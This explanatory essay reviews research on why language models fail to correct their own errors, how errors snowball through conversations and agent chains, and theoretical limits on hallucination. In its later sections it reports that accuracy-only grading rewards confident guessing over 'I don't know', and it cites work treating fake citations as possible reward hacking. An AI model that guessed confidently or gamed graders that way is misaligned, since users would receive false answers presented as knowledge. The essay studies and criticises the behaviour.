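blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's output / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop in accuracy. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without trained reasoning, on questions that ranged from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics.

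Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy with thinking off from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above the model's 84.3% with thinking on. The models evidently could correct these errors, since adding one word was enough to prompt the corrections.

Most real errors are probably harder for models to catch than planted ones. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message. The models then caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. A planted error is often one the model would never have made, so the model can easily correct it once something triggers a check. Tsui therefore treats the 64.5% as a product of the experiment's design, not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in use.

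The benefit of "Wait" needs a similar qualification, because a prompt to check helps only if the model can tell which answer is right. Every item in the test contains an error, so the scores don't measure how often the word would lead a model to abandon a right answer. When Zhao and colleagues used the same word to make several models reason longer about factual questions, accuracy mostly did not rise.

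### Training on text that backtracks

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five widely used collections of example responses, the median response contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the median response contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023 that developers train models on text containing a mistake, an acknowledgment of it and a correction. That same year, Cundy and Ermon proposed a backspace token that deletes the token before it, according to *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024). The 2024 paper describes models trained to abandon an unsafe response and start again, at most once. The new responses were almost always safe, even though the abandoned text stayed in the model's input. However, the task was to avoid harmful content,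 not to correct factual errors.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) pretrained models on school mathematics solutions in which a correction immediately follows each mistake, and the models' accuracy rose. They rarely made mistakes themselves, even when the training text contained many.

The approach has worked less well when developers add it after pretraining. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) inserted artificial errors into chains of thought and trained models to correct them. The models learned to fix the artificial errors but not their own, even in toy tasks. Tsui reduced the blind spot of Llama 3.1 8B by 76% by training it on 5,306 examples from reasoning models, but the test used planted errors, the kind that models in the other experiment also learned to fix.

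Reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem because the model trains on text it generates. Sinha and colleagues note that Ranzato and others proposed it as a remedy for exposure bias in 2015. Two recent variants deliberately start the model from mistakes. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) has the model continue from partial solutions that are already going wrong, and reports better recovery from misleading beginnings. *Pigeonholing* (2026) puts wrong answers into the training prompts. This made models much more robust to wrong answers in the input, though the paper does not claim protection against every kind of error.

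### Whether reasoning models now revise early mistakes

Reasoning models correct their own earlier mistakes more than ordinary models do. Those in Tsui's test had little or no blind spot. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measured how often responses with at least one detected failure still ended in the right answer. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary ones. The rates were still low (23.0% on a set of visual puzzles), and on LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, the ordinary models recovered more often.

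Models often appear to check their answers without changing them. *First Try Matters* (2025) split long chains of thought at the first candidate answer and classified each later reflection. Most reflections confirmed the answer already given, and generally fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. That figure understates how well reflection corrects errors, because it also counts reflections on answers that were already right.

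Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, examined the first step of a model's reasoning, which they defined as everything before the first "Alternatively". They tested whether this step led to the right answer by making the model answer immediately after it. When it did not, final accuracy was 40% lower on average. The drop also appeared among questions of similar difficulty, which suggests that hard questions alone do not explain it.

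The team then wrote the first step themselves, using either a correct solution with the final answer removed or the same solution with the answer changed by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. A small DeepSeek-R1 model got 94.8% of the questions right after the correct version and 28.5% after the altered one. Qwen3-8B got 71.4% and 37.0%. Some of this gap reflects the help the correct version gave, since it was nearly a complete solution, rather than harm from the error. In the same team's broader test of eight models, a faulty first step lowered accuracy by at most 11.4%.

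Isolating the harm from a wrong start requires comparing it with no start at all. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 11 reasoning models in *Contextual Drag*. They put one or two wrong solutions by other models into the prompt and told the model to verify each before writing its own. The table shows average scores across four sets of competition mathematics problems, with each set weighted equally.

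| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.7% | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | 35.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.7% | 17.5% | 21.1% |

The sets contain only 60 questions between them, all of which the team chose because three open-weight models sometimes got them right and sometimes wrong. GPT-5's loss of 3 points could therefore be chance, but the other losses are too large for that. (Gemini 3 Pro lost about 2 points. Its scores on one of the four sets are identical to Gemini 2.5 Pro's under all three conditions, so there may be a copying error in the table.)

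Telling the model that the draft was wrong did not prevent the drop on most tests. The team could see why in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer in structure to that draft than solutions written without one. When the models correctly rejected the draft themselves, the OpenReasoning-Nemotron models returned to about their normal accuracy or above it, but gpt-oss-20b remained far below its normal accuracy.

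These drafts were in the prompt, where Tsui found errors easier to correct. The two findings are compatible because Tsui compared the same error in two positions, while Cheng and colleagues compared having an error with having none. A model can do better when an error is presented as someone else's rather than its own, and still do worse than it would with no error at all.

Models also struggle to recover from errors in their reasoning. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted whole chains of thought into the reasoning of five DeepSeek-R1 models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Some chains solved the question wrongly and others dealt with a different question. Accuracy fell sharply in both cases. When asked separately, the models could usually tell that a chain was about another question, but they often continued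 such chains anyway. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after wrong solutions helped considerably, though accuracy stayed far below what the models achieved without an inserted chain.

Earlier mistakes are a harder problem for agents because their mistakes have effects outside the text. In 727 agent runs with at least one error, *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that the agent finished the task 60.0% of the time when it recovered from every error and 20.6% when it recovered from none. Agents that recovered from only some errors did no better, finishing 18.0% of the time. *SecondChance* (2026) required complete recovery, which the best model it tested, GPT-6.1-sol, achieved in 16% of cases on its own and 27% with a repair plan.

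### Images and chains of models

Models that read images can also base an answer on an earlier false statement instead of the image. Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) built 4,973 conversations about photographs for *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*. In each conversation, an earlier reply attributed to the model describes the photograph falsely, and the user then asks a question that the photograph answers. They also asked every question without the false description.

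When asked for a short answer, the open models lost between 31 and 73 points of accuracy. The smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 fell from 71.2% to 15.0%. OpenAI's GPT-4V fell much less, from 60.5% to 52.0%, and sometimes corrected the description. In a smaller trial with false descriptions that the models had produced themselves, more than 59% of the answers repeated the false claim, even though the models had answered the same questions correctly when asked them separately.

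Developers often pass one model's output to another. Tsui suggests this might help, because the second model then receives the error as someone else's. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), Singh and Pawar tested a chain of four agents that wrote financial analyses without checking each other's work. They planted 346 false statements at the first stage. GPT-4o, as a checker, detected 72.0% of them at that stage but only 50.9% at the last, and 23.7% reached the final output completely undetected. As a false figure moved through the chain, it became part of a calculation, then a sentence, then a conclusion, and each was harder to trace to its source.

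The timing of the checks mattered more than whether there were any. Checking only at the end left 58.4% of the false statements in place, barely fewer than with no check. Checking at each handoff with the same tools left 16.2% in place.

### Why temperature and beam search leave the mistake in place

Temperature rescales the probabilities of the next token but doesn't change the text they depend on, so a mistake in that text still affects every token after it. A higher temperature might occasionally produce a "Wait" that the model would not otherwise have written, but it produces other unlikely words too. Sinha and colleagues saw the same decline in performance over many turns at temperature 0 as at the recommended settings, and a majority vote helped only marginally.

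Beam search can avoid a mistake only if a text without it stays on the list and ends up more probable than the texts that contain it. Once every text on the list contains the mistake, the search cannot remove it, because each step only adds tokens.

Random sampling helps if it restarts from a point before the mistake. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) returned to the last sound passage in failed reasoning and sampled new continuations from there. Some failures persisted, but in others at least one continuation reached the right answer. To use this method, a developer has to know where the reasoning went wrong.

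A cruder method is to delete old text whether or not it is wrong. Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy by showing the model only its most recent turns, which works for a running total because the model needs only the latest total. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* omits some of a model's own earlier replies and reports that 36.4% of user messages in long conversations make sense without any of the history. Deleting history can make an agent perform worse, as the title of *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) indicates, because removing the record of a mistaken action does not undo the action.

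A decoding method can weaken the influence of an earlier error by also using probabilities that the model computes from different text. Zhong and colleagues did this for images, adjusting the model's output probabilities with a second set to give the picture and the current question more weight. This prevented more than 24% of the errors caused by earlier false descriptions, without any training.

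## What extra computation can supply and what it cannot

In 2025, OpenAI reported that DeepSeek-V3, a model that answers without reasoning first, got two simple questions wrong. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. Asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, it gave three different wrong dates.

Extra computation fixes the letter count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out and correctly counts one D. The question contains everything needed to answer it, although the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as separate letters. But if the model learned nothing about the date of the birthday in training, no amount of reasoning will produce it except by luck.

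Temperature, beam search, voting and step-by-step reasoning all leave the model's weights unchanged. Theorists have proved limits on what a model can compute in one pass and on what any procedure can extract from a fixed model. Both proofs rest on assumptions that real questions only partly meet.

### What one pass can compute

Most large language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. The layers run one after another, and each processes all the tokens of the text in parallel. A longer question therefore adds work within each layer but doesn't change the number of successive steps before the model produces the next token.

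*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that circuits made of threshold gates can reproduce whatever a transformer computes in one pass. A threshold gate checks whether at least a set number of its inputs are 1, so one gate can decide a majority vote among any number of voters. The circuits in this proof have a fixed number of layers, and their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The problems that such circuits can solve for inputs of every length make up the class TC⁰. A single pass of a transformer therefore cannot exactly solve any problem outside TC⁰ for inputs of every length.

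The proof assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows at most logarithmically with the input's length. This assumption looks safe because real models store each number in a fixed 16 or 32 bits, which is a stricter limit for long enough inputs, and *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far more precision than anyone could use in practice.

It is less certain that the questions about flights and primes lie outside TC⁰. Deciding whether a route exists is among the hardest problems in a class called L, which contains the problems a computer can solve with very little memory. If any problem in L lies outside TC⁰, this one does. Complexity theorists generally expect that, but nobody has proved it. (One-way flights don't make the problem easier, because a two-way connection is just a pair of one-way flights.)

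For primes, Zhang and colleagues must also assume that no program can test whether a number is prime with so little memory. They restate this assumption as a claim about factoring, but factoring is a different task, because a program can show that a number is composite without finding its factors.

A bigger problem for the theorem's relevance is that it concerns inputs that grow without limit, while the experiment used numbers below 20,000 and networks of 14 cities. A circuit with two layers of gates could identify all 2,094 primes between 1,000 and 20,000. The first layer would have one gate for each prime, which checks whether the 15 binary digits of the input match that prime, and the second would have a single gate that checks whether any of the others found a match.

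A large transformer could therefore, in principle, recognise every prime in the test in one pass, so the theorem doesn't explain why GPT-4 called 9677 composite. The error reflects what GPT-4 had learned to do in one pass, and possibly a bias towards one answer. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that their results don't rule out success on small inputs.

### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that their proof does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output. A model does this when it writes out its reasoning. Each new token requires another pass, which can use the results of all earlier passes, so the number of successive computational steps grows with the length of the text.

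To test 9677, a model can divide it by each of the 25 primes up to 97 and write down whether there is a remainder. For the flights, it can list the cities reached so far and extend the list until it finds no new ones. Each pass then does only a small part of the work. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* cites a paper whose title states the general result, *Chain of thought empowers transformers to solve inherently serial problems*.

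This result concerns what a transformer could compute, and a particular model may still carry out the steps badly, as LLaMA-2 did when it reasoned about primes. Some calculations are also too long for any chain of thought, as in OpenAI's example of asking a model to decrypt a message. The question may fully determine the answer, but no known method finds it in a reasonable time without the key, so the only good response is "I don't know".

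### Information that the weights do not hold

Zhao and colleagues approach the birthday problem with information theory. They consider questions whose answers nobody can work out, which they call arbitrary facts, a term they take from OpenAI's paper. Each question has m possible answers, all equally likely in advance, and knowing the answers to other questions gives no clue. Their argument runs as follows:

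1. Training leaves the model M with some information, possibly none, about the right answer A. After that, M does not change.
2. A procedure sends M a query and receives text or token probabilities. It may use them to choose the next query, and it can repeat this as often as it likes. The result is a record T of queries and responses.
3. The procedure computes its final answer R from the question, the record and perhaps some random numbers.
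4. Nothing in steps 2 and 3 consults an outside source. The right answer can therefore influence R only through M.

It follows that

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

The data-processing inequality is a standard theorem stating that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. Information here means mutual information, written I, which is the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is usually measured in bits, and one bit halves the number of equally likely candidates. Knowing the season in which someone was born, for instance, gives 2 bits of information about their birthday.

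A second standard result, Fano's inequality, turns the limit on information into a limit on accuracy. In the form that Zhao and colleagues use,

probability of error ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + 1) / log₂ m

with "I don't know" counted as an error. A birthday has 365 possible answers if one ignores leap years, and log₂ 365 is about 8.51. With no information held, the error rate must be at least 1 − 1/8.51, or 88%. With 2 bits, it must be at least 1 − 3/8.51, or 65%.

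A random guess is wrong 99.7% of the time, so the first of these figures is loose. It is loose because the formula uses 1 as a convenient overestimate of the exact term. Keeping the exact term gives a sharper bound.

| Information held about the birthday | Lowest error rate, simple form | Lowest error rate, exact form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 88.3% | 99.7% |
| 2 bits | 64.8% | 65.6% |
| 4 bits | 41.3% | 41.5% |
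| 8.51 bits (the exact date) | 0% | 0% |

Even the exact form gives only a lower limit on the error rate, because it has to allow for the kind of information that reduces errors most. A model that held only the season of each person's birthday would have 2 bits about each one, but its best guess would be wrong 98.9% of the time. A model that held the exact date for 23.5% of people and nothing about the rest would also average 2 bits per person, and it would be wrong about 76% of the time.

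The bound also limits how often a model can answer without hallucinating. Accuracy cannot exceed (I + 1) / log₂ m, which is about 35% for birthdays with 2 bits. Any answers beyond that share must be wrong:

hallucination rate ≥ answer rate − (I(A; M) + 1) / log₂ m

A model that answers 40% of such questions must get at least 5% of all the questions wrong, and one that answers 90% must get at least 55% wrong. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar when longer reasoning made gpt-oss-20b answer more often but not more accurately. They present the higher answer rate as an observation that the theory does not predict.

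### Why one bound covers all the remedies

Step 2's definition of a procedure covers every method tested so far that relies on a model's output. Temperature and voting add only random draws, which contain no information about anyone's birthday, and beam search only examines more of the same probabilities. In step-by-step reasoning, each query is the question followed by what the model has already written, so recalled facts and invented details both come from the same weights.

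The prompt must not supply information about the answer. "Let's think step by step" meets this condition because it is the same for every question. A prompt that contains a relevant document, or a partial solution written by someone who knows the answer, does not meet it. Such prompts can raise accuracy above the limit that the weights would impose.

The two inequalities also need different premises. Data processing requires only that the model is fixed and that nothing else supplies information about the answer. The simple Fano formula additionally assumes that all the candidates are equally likely. If one answer is far more common than the others, a model can score well by always choosing it, and Zhao and colleagues give a more general version for such cases:

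probability of error ≥ (H − I(A; M) − 1) / log₂ m

H is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone consults the model. When all m answers are equally likely, H equals log₂ m and the formula reduces to the earlier one. On yes/no questions, log₂ m is 1 and H is at most 1, so both formulas give a lower limit on the error rate of zero or less, which is always satisfied. The simple bound therefore adds nothing to the results on primes, senators and flights.

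Real facts are seldom fully arbitrary. A surname may suggest a nationality, and a list of kings can help a model name the tenth. Such connections raise the amount of information in the weights and make that amount harder to estimate, but the inequalities still hold with the higher figure.

### When the model holds the answer but gives another

A model can hold all the information it needs and still be wrong every time. Suppose it always gave a false date the highest probability and the right date the second highest. Anyone who knew this could find every birthday from the model's probabilities, so the model would hold all 8.51 bits and the bound would allow an error rate of zero. Greedy decoding would still answer every question wrong.

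The bound is therefore an upper limit on accuracy, and no procedure is guaranteed to come near it. It does not usefully limit errors where the weights contain the fact but the model ranks a popular falsehood higher, or where a classifier can identify "Volvo Buses" although the model never writes it.

This weakens the bound as an explanation of the closed-book results. Zhao and colleagues distinguish a compute-limited case, where the model has enough information but fails to use it, from an information-limited case, where it has too little. They did not measure how much information any model held about the SimpleQA answers, which would be very hard. Flat accuracy could mean the facts are missing, or that longer reasoning is a poor way to reach them. GPT-5's accuracy doubled when reasoning was turned on, so it must have held many facts that it did not state when answering directly.

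One of their published examples could belong to either case. A FRAMES question asks for the central antagonist of a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* released ten years before it. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b dates *Wonderlands* to 2024, picks a game from 2014 and answers "The Ark". The reference answer is Handsome Jack, from *Borderlands 2*, which came out in 2012.

The model's reasoning includes *Borderlands 2* and, in brackets, the correct year for *Wonderlands*, 2022. The model then wrongly outputs that the two games are not ten years apart and returns to 2024. The weights evidently held some information about the right year, or at least produced it as a guess, but the date the model had already adopted influenced its answer more. The question also mixes recall with arithmetic, and Zhao and colleagues accept that extra computation may help with one and not the other.

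### The same model with and without search

To test the distinction, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which require hard-to-find information. One question asks for the title of a 1980s animated film, given that a 2023 article discussed its allegorical theme and that someone with the same name as the article's author received a certain architecture medal. The model answered the questions both with a search tool and from memory, using different amounts of reasoning.

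| Condition | Accuracy, less to more reasoning | Hallucination rate, less to more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| With search | 41.2% → 53.0% | 16.6% → 8.0% |
| Without search | No change | Up by more than 10 points |

With search, more reasoning improved both accuracy and the hallucination rate. The model answered about as often (61% of the questions, up from 58%), but the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 29% to 13%. Without search, it used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens and was no more accurate. Its hallucination rate rose, so it must have answered more questions and got the extra ones wrong.

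The theory predicts this result. A search tool can add information about the answer, so the limit becomes the information in the model and the search results together. The test covers only one model. With 200 questions, a difference of 12 points has a standard error of about 5, assuming the two sets of answers are independent. Both improvements with search are a little over twice their standard errors.

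In this comparison, a model that reasons for longer with a search tool can also run more searches, so it may do better because it finds more evidence rather than because it uses its evidence better. Giving the model a fixed set of documents and varying only the length of its reasoning would separate these effects.

### Why training produces confident guesses

Missing information explains why a model cannot give the right birthday, but not why it gives a wrong one when it could say "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues trace these wrong answers to both stages of training in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the peer-reviewed successor to OpenAI's 2025 paper.

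They start with pretraining and assume, generously, that every statement in the training text is true. They then compare writing an answer with a simpler task, which is to judge whether a given answer is valid. The test for this task contains equal shares of true statements and randomly chosen false ones. A language model can take it by calling a statement valid when its probability exceeds a threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

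error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ

where V and E are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. A calibrated model gives statements probabilities that match how often they occur. If a model has no way to tell a true birthday from a false one, it misjudges about half the test, and the bound on its writing errors approaches 100%. V/E is small here because each person has 364 wrong dates.

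As a rule of thumb, the hallucination rate for arbitrary facts after pretraining is at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The model may well remember a birthday that it saw once, but the share of facts that appear only once in the training text is a good estimate of how often a new question will concern a fact that never appeared. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians also use for other kinds of unseen cases. Country capitals appear many times in the training text, so few are missing and models rarely get them wrong.

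Pretraining pushes a model to state a person's birthday even when it has not learned the date. Texts about people usually give a date, and a calibrated model has to give one about as often as the texts do. Its probability is then spread over the whole year, and 364 of the 365 dates are wrong. A model that said "I don't know" more often would avoid these errors but would predict the training text less well.

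OpenAI's 2025 version gives the exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, w is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. With s at 20% and perfect calibration, the correction for N lowers the guaranteed minimum to about 8% for a million examples, but only to about 18% for 100 million.

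Of the theorem's premises, calibration is the most likely to fail in a finished product. OpenAI reprints measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The theorem therefore describes the model at the end of pretraining, and hallucinations are not inevitable afterwards. For example, a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and responds "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates.

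### How grading rewards a guess

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucinations, and compare the results on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The 2025 version of OpenAI's "Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at best. A search tool doesn't change the incentive, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing.

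Kalai and colleagues tested four models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the program returned the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. This reduced errors for all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

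Their remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs L points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right exceeds

t = L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 3 sets it at 75%. (The 2025 version wrongly gives the penalty for 75% as 2.) Even a small penalty can change a ranking. On SimpleQA, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it makes so many more errors that any penalty above about 0.04 points puts it behind. At a penalty of 1 point, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

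### Objections to the account

The proof about grading shows which response earns the highest expected score, but not how much of any model's guessing comes from developers' pursuit of scores. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of capability and an incentive to guess as causes but do not separate them by experiment. It proposes separating them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model can retrieve about equally little for both kinds of question, but the honest answers differ. The paper describes this work as a complement to the theory rather than a correction.

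Zhao and colleagues found that longer reasoning often turned abstentions into wrong answers, and they present this as evidence for the incentive account. The result is compatible with training that rewards guesses, but they varied the length of the reasoning, not the models' training or grading. Two of their models also abstained more as they reasoned longer.

Another criticism, made in *Innovation* (2026), is that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defines truth only by what the source of the training text contains. If a model were trained on Wikipedia, true statements missing from Wikipedia would count as hallucinations, and false statements found there would not. The later papers define errors more generally but still assume that the training text contains none. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher, because models also learn falsehoods that people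 repeat.

Developers can also resist the incentive to guess. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it often abstains and scores slightly below the older o4-mini on accuracy.
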